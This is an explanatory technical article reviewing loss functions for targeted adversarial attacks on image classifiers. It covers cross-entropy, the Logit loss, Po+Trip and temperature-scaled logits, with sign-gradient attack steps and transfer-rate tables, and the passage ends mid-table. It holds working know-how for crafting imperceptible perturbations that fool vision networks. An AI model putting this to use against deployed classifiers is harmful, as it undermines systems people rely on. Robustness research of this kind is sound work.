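# Logit-based objective functions for targeted adversarial attacks: target logits, margins and temperature-scaled losses

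## Targeted attacks, logits and transfer between networks

A targeted adversarial attack makes a small change to an image so that a neural network assigns it to a class the attacker has chosen. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice, so a photograph of a dog still looks like a dog even though the network labels it an airplane. To find such a change, the attacker picks an objective function, or loss, which is a number computed from the network's output that falls as the output moves toward the chosen class. The attacker then adjusts the pixels step by step to lower the loss. Most attacks use cross-entropy, which is also used to train classifiers. Other objectives work directly on the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The choice of objective matters most when the attacker wants the image to work on a network other than the one used to make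 it.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier has two parts. A long stack of layers converts the image x into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x). In ResNet-50, a common choice in this research, the list has 2,048 entries. A final linear layer then computes a score for each class i:

z_i = W_i·φ(x) + b_i

The logit of class i is z_i = W_i·φ(x) + b_i, where φ(x) is the feature vector of the input x, W_i is the learned weight vector for class i, and b_i is a learned constant. It can be any real number. The dot product W_i·φ(x) equals the length of W_i times the length of φ(x) times the cosine of the angle between them, so a logit can rise because the feature vector has grown longer or because it has turned toward the weight vector of that class.

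The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 10 to all three logits does not change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits: log(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j. The network's label is the class with the highest logit, so an attack on target class t succeeds once z_t exceeds every other logit. Raising z_t does not guarantee this, since the other logits may rise as well.

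Cross-entropy is −log p_t, which equals −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j). If the middle class in the example is the target, the cross-entropy is about 1.41. The loss approaches zero and flattens out as p_t approaches 1.

### What the attacker knows and may change

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, distinguish targeted adversarial examples, which must receive one specified label, from non-targeted ones (now usually called "untargeted"), which can receive any wrong label. Targeted attacks are much harder on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because only one label counts as success, compared with 999 for an untargeted attack. Untargeted errors can also be trivial. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, give the example of a network that mistakes one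 breed of sled dog for another. To get more interesting mistakes, they targeted the class that the network rated least likely for the original image.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the network under attack, so they build the altered image using a different network and hope that the error carries over. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, call the network used to build the image the surrogate and the network under attack the victim. They distinguish transfer attacks, which get no feedback from the victim, from attacks that query it repeatedly and learn from its scores or labels.

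The attacker must also keep the change small. Most researchers in this area limit the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single colour value of any pixel. The usual limit, written ε, is 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, or 16/255 when pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Kurakin and colleagues chose 16 as their maximum because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if at all. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 268,203 values in a 299 by 299 colour image by the full 16.

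### The iterative sign-gradient attack

Nearly all the experiments on these objectives use some version of one algorithm. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a one-step form in 2014, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step many times with a smaller stride, and their version became known as I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM. A targeted attack starts from the original image and repeats the following:

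1. Feed the current image to the surrogate and compute the loss L from the logits.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the pixels, which gives the rate at which L would change if each colour value rose slightly.
3. Discard everything about the gradient except the sign of each entry.
4. Move each colour value by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Clip the result: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255.

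Each iteration of the targeted attack computes x_{k+1} = Clip(x_k − α·sign(∇L(x_k))). The untargeted version computes the loss for the true class and adds the step instead of subtracting it.

Step sizes and iteration counts vary considerably. Kurakin and colleagues used a step of 1 and, at a limit of 16, 20 iterations. Some later attacks divide the limit evenly over the iterations so that no pixel can exceed it. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) used a step of 2 and 300 iterations, and later work on targeted attacks has often kept that number of iterations. With a step of 2, a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit of 16 after eight iterations. The remaining iterations rearrange a perturbation that already uses much of the allowed range.

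Targeted attacks rarely succeed in a single step. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked groups of six networks at once with a generous perturbation limit of 48. Single-step FGSM moved at most 0.5% of the images to the target class on the networks it attacked, while the iterative I-FGSM moved over 99%. A small geometric study by Liu and colleagues suggests why. They moved one image along one network's gradient and along a second, random direction, and recorded the labels that five networks gave across the resulting plane. No network produced more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so a single straight move would miss most targets however far it went.

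The third step of the algorithm keeps only the sign of the gradient and discards its size, which strongly affects any comparison of objectives. According to *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), this use of the sign is the only difference between I-FGSM and ordinary projected gradient steps. A gradient entry of 0.0001 moves its pixel as far as an entry of 1,000, so multiplying a loss by any positive constant does not change the attack.

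The chain rule makes the point more precise. For any objective computed from the logits,

∇_x L = Σ_i (∂L/∂z_i) ∇_x z_i

so the gradient is a weighted sum of the directions that raise the individual logits, and the objective supplies the weights. If all the weights shrink by the same factor, the signs stay as they were and so does the step. If the weight on one class shrinks relative to the weight on another, the signs of some entries can flip and the attack takes a different path. An explanation that credits an objective's success to larger gradients is thus incomplete for this algorithm. It has to add that the balance between classes changes too, or that the gradients would otherwise become so small that rounding errors swamp them. The argument is weaker when an attack adds up gradients from several networks before taking the sign, because a network with larger gradients then has more influence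 on the sum.

### Momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing

Plain I-FGSM works very well on the surrogate but transfers poorly to other networks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, for untargeted attacks built on Inception-v3. Using many steps instead of one raised the success rate on Inception-v3 itself from 64.6% to 99.9%, but lowered it on the related Inception-v4 from 23.5% to 14.8%. They describe the problem as overfitting, because the perturbation comes to depend on peculiarities of the surrogate, much as a model can memorise its training data. Three modifications to I-FGSM counter this overfitting and appear in most of the experiments on targeted objectives.

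Momentum (MI), from Dong and colleagues, replaces the current gradient with a running total:

g_{k+1} = μ·g_k + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

The attack then takes the sign of g_{k+1}. The factor μ sets how fast old gradients fade, and at the usual value of 1 they do not fade. Because the scale of the gradient varies between iterations, each gradient is divided by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This gives each iteration the same total weight, so here too a factor common to the whole gradient cancels out. In their untargeted tests of transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, momentum raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8%.

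Dong, Pang and colleagues introduced gradient smoothing (TI, for translation-invariant) in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019). They wanted a perturbation that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shift of up to 10 pixels in each direction would take 441 passes through the network. If a small shift barely changes the gradient, as they assumed, then blurring a single gradient with a fixed kernel gives about the same result as averaging over all the shifted images. They designed the method to attack networks with built-in defences, which rely on different regions of the image than ordinary networks do. A smaller kernel works better against ordinary networks.

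Xie and colleagues proposed random resizing and padding (DI, for diverse inputs). At each iteration, with probability 0.5, the attack enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels, pads it with zeros to 330, and computes the gradient through this altered copy. In the same Inception test, DI raised untargeted transfer from 14.8% to 35.5%, and DI with momentum reached 63.9%. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant that shrinks the padded image back to its original size, which permits much stronger distortions. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input transformations do not reliably help when the surrogate is a robust network, and that resizing causes most of the harm.

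When Zhao and colleagues tested DI, MI and TI separately on targeted attacks, DI produced substantial transfer, while MI and TI each hardly improved on a poor baseline. They suggest that DI makes the gradient toward the target class more general because it applies new random changes at every iteration, whereas TI applies the same smoothing throughout and MI only stabilizes the update direction. Their main experiments combine all three methods with the objective, so the resulting transfer rates reflect their combined effect, and much of the transfer may be due to DI.

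### Test images, networks and the measure of success

The usual test set is 1,000 images from a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the organisers gathered pictures that weren't in any public dataset, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released the 1,000 test images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for final scoring. Each development image comes with a true label and an assigned target label, so research groups can attack the same images toward the same targets.

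*SCOOTER* (2025), which presents a framework for human evaluation of adversarial images, rejected the set partly because some pictures carry watermarks or look edited, and because all have a standard size. The paper also calls for victim networks that classify the unaltered images correctly, since otherwise some errors would count as successful attacks even though the attack didn't cause them. This matters less for targeted attacks, because a network that misclassifies the original image will seldom have picked the assigned target.

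Four convolutional networks recur as surrogates and victims. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 add skip connections, which carry information past intermediate layers, and Inception-v3 runs filters of several sizes side by side. Newer studies add vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them through a mechanism called attention. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes four of these (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and shrinks all images to 224 by 224 pixels. Wang and colleagues point out that the torchvision library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust versions, trained on more heavily altered images. Two papers that attack "ResNet-50" may therefore be attacking networks with different weights.

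Success is measured by the targeted transfer rate, which is the share of all altered images that the victim assigns to the target class, not just to any wrong class. Liu and colleagues called this the matching rate. The survey by Gu and colleagues instead divides by the number of images that succeed on the surrogate, so the two rates agree only when every image does. If 500 of 1,000 images succeed on the surrogate and 200 of those also succeed on the victim, the survey's formula gives 40%, while the share of all images is 20%.

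### Early evidence on transfer

The first large study of targeted transfer on ImageNet found that targeted attacks rarely transferred. Liu and colleagues took 100 images, chose for each a target far in meaning from the true class, and attacked five networks one at a time. The surrogate classified every attacked image as its target. The other four networks did so for only 0% to 4% of the images, even though the average distortion was larger than a limit of 16 would allow. Larger perturbations did not improve transfer. Untargeted attacks of similar size caused errors on 61% to 95% of the images, depending on the pair of networks.

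Attacking several networks together did help. The fifth network classified 11% to 46% of images built on the other four as the target class. Dong and colleagues, citing this work in their momentum paper, called targeted transfer from a single ImageNet network "impossible" and reported targeted results only for groups of surrogates. With six surrogates and a perturbation limit of 48, their targeted success rate was 11% to 18% on ordinary victim networks and under 1% on those trained to resist attacks.

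Zhao and colleagues overturned the pessimistic view in 2020. Earlier studies had typically stopped after 20 iterations or fewer, which is enough for an untargeted attack to level off but far too few for a targeted one. With random resizing and 300 iterations, attacks using a single surrogate made some victim networks assign a large share of images to the target class. The benefit of the extra iterations depended heavily on the objective, and attacks using cross-entropy improved little over the last 200.

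## Why cross-entropy stops improving a targeted attack

An attack that minimises cross-entropy gains most of its transfer early. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, attacked ResNet-50 using momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing, and tested the images on DenseNet-121. The targeted transfer rate was 27.0% after 20 iterations, 40.2% after 100 and only 42.7% after 300. The Logit loss, which only raises the target logit, reached 71.8% after 300. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the target probability approaches 1. This is the usual explanation for the plateau, but it is incomplete because the attack uses only the gradient's sign.

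### The gradient of cross-entropy

The derivatives of the cross-entropy L with respect to the logits are

∂L/∂z_t = p_t − 1 and ∂L/∂z_i = p_i for each rival i

In the earlier example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the middle class as the target, the derivative is about −0.76 for the target and 0.67 and 0.09 for the other two classes. The derivatives always add up to zero because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the loss unchanged.

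With respect to the features, the gradient is

∂L/∂φ = Σ_{i≠t} p_i (W_i − W_t)

A step that lowers the cross-entropy loss moves the feature vector toward the target class's weight vector and away from those of the other classes. The movement away from each of the other classes is proportional to that class's probability, so it shrinks as the probability approaches zero.

With only two classes, the gradient depends on a single number, the margin m between the target and its one rival:

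1 − p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

This is about 0.0025 at a margin of 6, 0.00005 at 10 and 0.000000002 at 20. The gradient with respect to the target logit has the same size, so it becomes about a million times smaller as the margin rises from 6 to 20.

### The margin levels off

Weng and colleagues followed 50 images during attacks on ResNet-50. At each iteration, they recorded the three highest logits, which belonged to the target and two other classes, and the margin between the target and the 20 other classes with the highest logits. They averaged each value across the images. Under cross-entropy, the logits and the margin rose quickly in the first few iterations. The margin then levelled off near 10, and all three logits began to fall together. Under the Logit loss, the target logit and the margin kept rising.

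A common fall in the logits leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient formula allows it but doesn't explain why it happens. The gradient at this point is also larger than the two-class formula suggests. Twenty rivals with an average margin of 10 have a combined probability of at least 0.0009, about 20 times the two-class figure.

The margin flattened after a few iterations, but the transfer rate to DenseNet-121 still rose by 13 points between iterations 20 and 100. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, cross-entropy's transfer rate was below 1% on every victim at 20, 100 and 300 iterations. This attack was already failing at iteration 20, so a loss of progress late in the attack cannot explain the failure.

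### Why a small gradient is not enough

Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, attributed poor targeted transfer to a shrinking gradient. Using ten images and six networks, they found that the gradient with respect to the pixels shrank over 20 iterations. Zhao and colleagues gave the same explanation for the better performance of the Logit loss, whose derivative with respect to the target logit is always −1.

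Rewriting cross-entropy shows what the explanation leaves out. Define a smoothed margin

M = z_t − log Σ_{i≠t} exp(z_i)

The second term is slightly larger than the strongest rival's logit, so M is slightly smaller than the ordinary margin. Cross-entropy is then log(1 + exp(−M)), and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇_x L = −(1 − p_t) ∇_x M

The factor 1 − p_t is positive and the same for every pixel. It shrinks toward zero as the attack succeeds, but it never changes the sign of a gradient entry. In exact arithmetic, a sign-gradient attack on cross-entropy therefore takes the same steps as one that maximises M, and M has no upper limit at which its gradient must vanish. The same holds with gradient smoothing, which multiplies and adds gradient entries, and with random resizing, which changes only the image that enters the network.

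With two classes, M is the margin, so a sign-gradient attack produces the same images whether it uses cross-entropy or a loss that raises the margin without limit. The two-class case therefore shows why the gradient shrinks, but not why a sign-gradient attack would stall.

*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020), by contrast, argues that taking the sign cannot help once an image lies in a region where the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero. That would be true if the gradient were exactly zero, but a gradient that only approaches zero still has a sign.

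The usual momentum formula complicates this argument because it divides each new gradient by its norm, which again removes the factor 1 − p_t. Li and colleagues object that this division gives every iteration the same influence, and their printed algorithm omits it. Without the division, if an early gradient has size 1 and 300 later ones each have size 0.00005, the later ones add up to at most 0.015 and barely change the direction of the total. The vanishing-gradient explanation works as stated for such an attack. Zhao and colleagues include the division in their formula, and Weng and colleagues built on Zhao's code, so the explanation applies to those experiments only if the code departs from the formula.

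Li and colleagues call the resulting loss of variety "noise curing". Successive perturbations become nearly identical, and the attack can no longer change direction. They observed this under cross-entropy even with normalised gradients, and attributed it to the accumulated momentum. When old gradients do not decay, the newest one contributes only 1/20 of the total weight at iteration 20 and 1/300 at iteration 300. The newest gradient's share shrinks in this way under every objective, so momentum cannot by itself explain why cross-entropy does worse than the Logit loss.

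Other evidence counts against gradient size as the main cause. Zhao and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner loss, which uses the difference between logits and has no softmax to flatten it, transferred consistently worse than the Logit loss. *S4ST* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks that used different input transformations and found that gradient size correlated only weakly with transfer across them. Stronger settings of the same transformation often increased both, which may be why the link looks convincing when a study varies only one method.

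### When one or two rivals set the direction

If the size of the gradient does not matter, its direction may. The gradient of the smoothed margin is

∇_x M = ∇_x z_t − Σ_{i≠t} q_i ∇_x z_i, where q_i = p_i / (1 − p_t)

The weights q_i are the probabilities that softmax would give the rivals if the target class were removed. They add up to 1 and depend only on the gaps between the rivals' logits. If one rival's logit is 3 higher than another's and the rest are far lower, the top rival receives about 95% of the weight and the second about 5%. The attack then raises the target's logit mostly relative to that one rival's and gives almost no weight to hundreds of others.

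This could hurt transfer in two ways. Once the attack has pushed down the strongest rival class, another may replace it, so that successive steps partly undo each other. The strongest rivals on the surrogate may also differ from those on the victim, so the attack would push down classes that matter only to the surrogate. Both effects plausibly follow from the formula, but neither Weng and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues measured them directly.

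Weng and colleagues divided all the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy and kept the same sign step. Dividing by 5 raised transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 from 42.7% to 77.8%, while dividing by 0.5, which doubles the logits, lowered it to 19.5%. In the example of two rivals 3 logits apart, dividing by 5 changes their shares from 95% and 5% to about 65% and 35%. The results fit the direction explanation well. If the attack normalised its momentum, a change in gradient size alone could not have produced them. But dividing the logits also makes the gradient shrink more slowly, which would help an attack with unnormalised momentum too.

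This helps explain the plateau near 10. Cross-entropy mainly lowers the logits of the few closest rivals, whereas Weng and colleagues plotted the margin averaged over 20 rivals. An attack can therefore have little room left to improve the smoothed margin even when the average could still rise.

### Rounding errors

Because computers store numbers with limited precision, a very small gradient can lose accuracy or become exactly zero. A pixel whose gradient is exactly zero does not change, because the sign of zero is zero. Most work on this problem comes from white-box tests of networks trained to resist attacks.

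Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, distinguished underflow from rounding error. Underflow occurs when a number is too small to store and becomes zero. They estimated that exp(−Δ), where Δ is the gap between the two highest logits, underflows when Δ reaches about 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit. Rounding errors, which occur because the computer keeps only the leading digits of a number, appear at smaller gaps.

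Underflow can greatly weaken a cross-entropy attack. On one defended network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, most gaps between the two highest logits were in the thousands. The network's accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was 79.1%, and it fell to 40.1% when Yu and Xu rescaled the logits by that gap. On another network, trained with the TRADES method, the gaps stayed below 10 and rescaling lowered accuracy under attack only from 55.2% to 53.2%. The plateau on ResNet-50 resembles the TRADES case, since a margin near 10 is far below the size at which 32-bit arithmetic underflows.

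Rounding is harder to dismiss, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers magnifies the relative error. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so at a two-class margin of 10, rounding p_t before computing p_t − 1 changes the result by less than 0.1%. Above a margin of about 17, p_t rounds to exactly 1 and the derivative for the target becomes zero, while the rivals keep their tiny positive derivatives. The attack would then lower the rivals' logits without raising the target's, so the gradient would change in direction as well as size. But the margins that Weng and colleagues recorded were much lower, and because they are averages over 20 rivals, they overstate the margin to the strongest one.

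Yu and Xu tested the effect of rounding by rescaling the logits at each iteration to keep the gap between the top two at a chosen value. In 16-bit arithmetic on the TRADES network, the attack was strongest when the gap was near 1, where their calculated relative error was also smallest. They concluded that rounding errors weaken cross-entropy attacks. They then repeated the test in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The gap at which the attack collapsed changed with the precision, as expected from underflow, but the rest of the curve kept a similar shape, and the result of the ordinary cross-entropy attack hardly changed.

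This last result weakens their conclusion about rounding. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, so if rounding caused the advantage of a gap near 1, that advantage should have largely disappeared. Rescaling also changes how the gradient is weighted across classes, and precision does not affect that weighting. In another experiment, Yu and Xu enlarged the logits until only a chosen number of classes had nonzero probabilities. The attack grew stronger as that number increased. This fits the direction explanation, although enlarging the logits also changed the balance among the remaining classes.

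Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, extended the theory to targeted attacks. Once the target has the highest logit, they bound the relative error by

ε_max / |c(1 − p_t) ∇_x(z_t − z_r)|

where c is the factor that multiplies the logits, z_r is the logit of the strongest rival, and p_t is the target probability after the multiplication. The numerator is the largest rounding error, which they set at 2⁻²³ for 32-bit arithmetic. The bound grows as p_t approaches 1, so the theory predicts more trouble after an attack has succeeded on the surrogate, which is when most of a 300-iteration attack takes place. However, it treats the rounding error as a fixed amount. Floating-point numbers keep about the same number of significant digits whether they are large or small, so the bound is most relevant to subtractions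 such as p_t − 1 and may exaggerate the error elsewhere. All their experiments were untargeted.

Two narrower studies show that numerical problems can arise in ordinary software. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), on adversarial attacks in voting, attributes gradients of exactly zero to 32-bit arithmetic and to TensorFloat-32, a less precise format that PyTorch uses for convolutions on some hardware. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) examines the common practice of averaging the loss over a batch of N images, which divides every gradient by N. It compares averaged and summed losses in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic and attributes weaker attacks to the averaging. Dividing by N does not change a sign step in exact arithmetic, so any effect on such a step would have to come from limited precision.

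A direct test supported the underflow explanation, but at gaps far larger than those in the ResNet-50 experiment. The test of the other numerical explanation, rounding, was mostly negative. Rerunning the targeted transfer attack in 64-bit arithmetic would settle rounding's role in that attack, and replacing cross-entropy with the smoothed margin would isolate the effect of gradient size. Neither Weng and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report these comparisons.

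### Po+Trip, the first remedy

Li and colleagues proposed a loss whose gradient would grow as the image approached the target. Their method, which later papers call Po+Trip, combines a Poincaré distance with a triplet term. The Poincaré distance comes from a geometry where all points lie inside a ball of radius 1 and distances grow without limit toward its surface.

The method divides the vector of logits z by the sum of its absolute values, which gives u = z/‖z‖₁. The target is a vector v with 0.9999 in the position of the target class and zeros elsewhere. An entry of exactly 1 would put v on the surface, infinitely far from every point inside. The distance is

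L_Po = arccosh(1 + δ), where δ = 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))

The triplet term pushes the image away from its original class o:

L_Trip = max(0, D_t − D_o + γ), where D_i = 1 − |z_i| / ‖z‖₂

The total loss is L_Po + λL_Trip, with γ = 0.007 and λ = 0.01. Li and colleagues added the second term because the victim model gave more images their original label when the attack used the Poincaré distance alone.

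On ImageNet, the formulas behave differently from the geometric picture because u stays close to the centre of the ball, where distances do not grow sharply. If the target logit is 20 and the other 999 logits have an average absolute value of 1.5, the target entry of u is only about 0.013. The loss falls only from about 9.91 to 9.88 as the target logit rises from zero to 20. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that the Po+Trip loss stayed almost unchanged during an attack. The triplet term also becomes zero early. If the logit vector has a Euclidean norm of 60, this happens once the target logit exceeds the original class's logit by 0.42, assuming both are positive.

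Li and colleagues tested the method with 20 iterations, using groups of five networks as surrogates and a sixth as the victim. With random resizing, average targeted transfer was 29.1% under cross-entropy, 35.9% with the Poincaré distance and 38.0% with both terms. The method also succeeded more often than cross-entropy on the surrogates themselves (88.2% compared with 81.2%), so cross-entropy had left room for improvement even there.

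Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with single surrogates and 300 iterations. The targeted transfer rates were:

| Surrogate | Victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 42.6% | 54.7% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 30.4% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 10.9% | 7.7% |
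| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 3.5% | 2.7% |

Compared with cross-entropy, Po+Trip improved transfer from ResNet-50 but reduced it from DenseNet-121. With VGG-16 or Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the two losses differed by at most 0.6 points. The original advantage on groups of similar networks also depended on stopping early. Po+Trip led 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 iterations, but cross-entropy led 87.7% to 84.4% after 100.

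Po+Trip sometimes did worst of all on groups of surrogates with different architectures. Zhao and colleagues argue that its growing gradients make the steps too large, so the attack overshoots good solutions on the uneven loss surface of a mixed group. This explanation has the same problem as the vanishing-gradient one, because their attack moved each pixel by a fixed step of 2, whatever the size of the gradient. They also found that changing the step size made little difference to any of the three losses.

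A different mechanism is possible if the attack computes a separate loss for each surrogate and sums the gradients. Cross-entropy then gives more influence to networks that the attack has not yet fooled, because 1 − p_t is larger for them. A loss whose gradient grows near the target would instead give more influence to networks that the attack has already fooled. This would not apply to Li and colleagues' method, which averages the logits of all surrogates before computing one loss.

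Results with Po+Trip also cast doubt on the diagnosis that inspired it. Li and colleagues found that the Poincaré gradient grew mildly over the iterations on their ten images. But Weng and colleagues found that the margin leveled off under Po+Trip much as it did under cross-entropy, only slightly later, and that the logits then fell together in the same way. The margin can therefore stall even under a loss that has no softmax and was designed to keep its gradient large.

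## Maximising the target logit

After finding that cross-entropy stalls, Zhao and colleagues removed the softmax from the objective and kept only the target logit:

L = −z_t

Minimising this Logit loss maximises z_t. At every iteration, the loss has a derivative of −1 with respect to the target logit and zero with respect to every other logit. The sign step discards the gradient's magnitude, so the constant −1 may matter less than the absence of the rival classes from the gradient.

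### One iteration

With momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing, one iteration of the attack works as follows:

1. The attack resizes and pads the current image at random, feeds it to the surrogate and reads z_t. It ignores the other 999 logits.
2. It works backwards through the network. Since z_t = W_t·φ(x) + b_t, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features is −W_t. The earlier layers convert this vector into a gradient for each colour value.
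3. It applies smoothing, momentum, the sign step and clipping as it would under any other loss.

The vector W_t is part of the trained network, so it is the same for every image and every iteration. This makes the gradient constant at the last layer only. The pixel gradient still changes, because the earlier layers respond differently as the image changes.

Cross-entropy differs in the second step. Apart from a positive factor that does not affect the sign step, its descent direction in feature space is

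W_t − Σ_{i≠t} q_i W_i

where q_i is again rival i's share of the probability left over by the target. The sum shifts whenever a different rival takes the lead. The Logit loss has no such term, so its direction in feature space never depends on which rival is strongest. (Cross-entropy approaches the same direction if the attacker divides the logits by a very large constant.)

### What the loss ignores

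The Logit loss does not penalise high logits for other classes. If all the logits rise by 10, the loss improves by 10 even though the image is no closer to being classified as the target.

A step of size η along W_t raises the target logit by η‖W_t‖² and rival i's logit by η W_i·W_t. The margin between them therefore changes by

η(‖W_t‖² − W_i·W_t)

Suppose the target class has a logit of 1 and a weight vector of length 1, while a competing class has a logit of 2 and a weight vector of length 2. If the cosine of the angle between the vectors is 0.75, their dot product is 1.5, and the competing logit rises by 1.5 for every 1 that the target logit rises. When the target logit has risen from 1 to 5, the competing logit has risen from 2 to 8. The loss has improved by 4, but the gap between the target logit and the higher competing logit has grown from 1 to 3.

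Cross-entropy works better in this case. With a single rival r, it moves the features along W_t − W_r. This changes the margin by η‖W_t − W_r‖², which is never negative, so the step cannot reduce the margin. In the example, a step with η = 1 lowers the target logit from 1 to 0.5 and the rival's from 2 to −0.5, so the target now has the higher logit.

The failure in the example requires the rival's weight vector to be longer than the target's. If the two have equal lengths, a step along W_t can't reduce the margin, though it may raise both logits. If the cosine between them is 0.8, the rival's logit rises by 0.8 for every 1 that the target's rises. This only approximates the real attack, which changes pixels and cannot move the features exactly along W_t.

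Weng and colleagues observed the milder pattern on ResNet-50, where long runs with the Logit loss substantially raised the logits of the two highest-scoring non-target classes, but the margin still grew. Weng, Luo and Li (2024) found in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* that the standard deviation of the logits across classes also keeps increasing along with the target logit during an attack.

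The other classes whose logits rise often resemble the target. In *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of an attack targeting "bulbul", a songbird, that may also leave "jay" and "jacamar" with high scores. Such classes probably share many features with the target, so their weight vectors point in directions similar to the target's.

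A class that scores below the target on the surrogate model can still be the victim model's top prediction. In one of their examples, ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a bulbul a probability of 0.96 for the correct class. After an attack toward "church", that probability was 0.0 on ResNet-50 but 0.87 on Inception-v3. They also split the non-target classes, excluding the original class, into those that ResNet-50 ranked in the top 500 and the rest. On three victim models, the higher-ranked classes also received more probability on average. The same was true of unaltered images, so part of the effect comes from networks ranking classes similarly even without an attack.

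The effect of ignoring rival classes was tested by adding terms to the Logit loss that lower the logits of the original class and, late in the attack, of ten other high-scoring classes. Transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 rose from 70.0% to 74.9%, and transfer in the opposite direction rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. With VGG-16 or Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the changes were at most 1 percentage point. For ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the two better surrogates, the added terms improved transfer far less than the switch from cross-entropy to the Logit loss had.

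### A slower start on the surrogate

Because the Logit loss does not push the original class down, it can take longer to change the label. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* compares it with cross-entropy in white-box attacks on ResNet-50, using 1,000 images and the gradient itself instead of its sign. The attacks scaled every step so that the pixel changes had the same total size. Cross-entropy needed 55 iterations on average to reach the target class, and the Logit loss needed 80. The paper attributes the difference to the first phase of the attack, when the original class holds most of the probability and cross-entropy lowers that class while raising the target.

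The experiment may not predict the speed of a sign-gradient attack. Cross-entropy took 116 iterations when the attack used only the gradient's sign, but the paper does not include a signed version of the single-logit loss for comparison. It does show that, over 250 iterations, the target logit levelled off under cross-entropy but not under the single-logit loss.

Zhao and colleagues found that, given enough iterations, both losses succeed equally well on the surrogate, but the Logit loss gives the target class a much higher probability and rank on the victim. White-box success is therefore almost useless for predicting which loss will transfer better.

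### Transfer from a single surrogate

Zhao and colleagues compared the losses on the 1,000 competition images, using all three modifications with a step of 2 and a limit of 16. The table gives targeted transfer rates after 20, 100 and 300 iterations.

| Surrogate | Victim | Cross-entropy (%) | Logit loss (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
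| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 7.7 / 10.8 / 10.9 | 13.5 / 35.3 / 38.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 1.9 / 3.3 / 3.5 | 2.7 / 6.9 / 7.6 |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.6 | 3.3 / 8.7 / 11.2 |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
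| VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | 0 / 0.1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.9 |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 0.6 / 2.1 / 2.4 | 0.8 / 1.6 / 2.9 |
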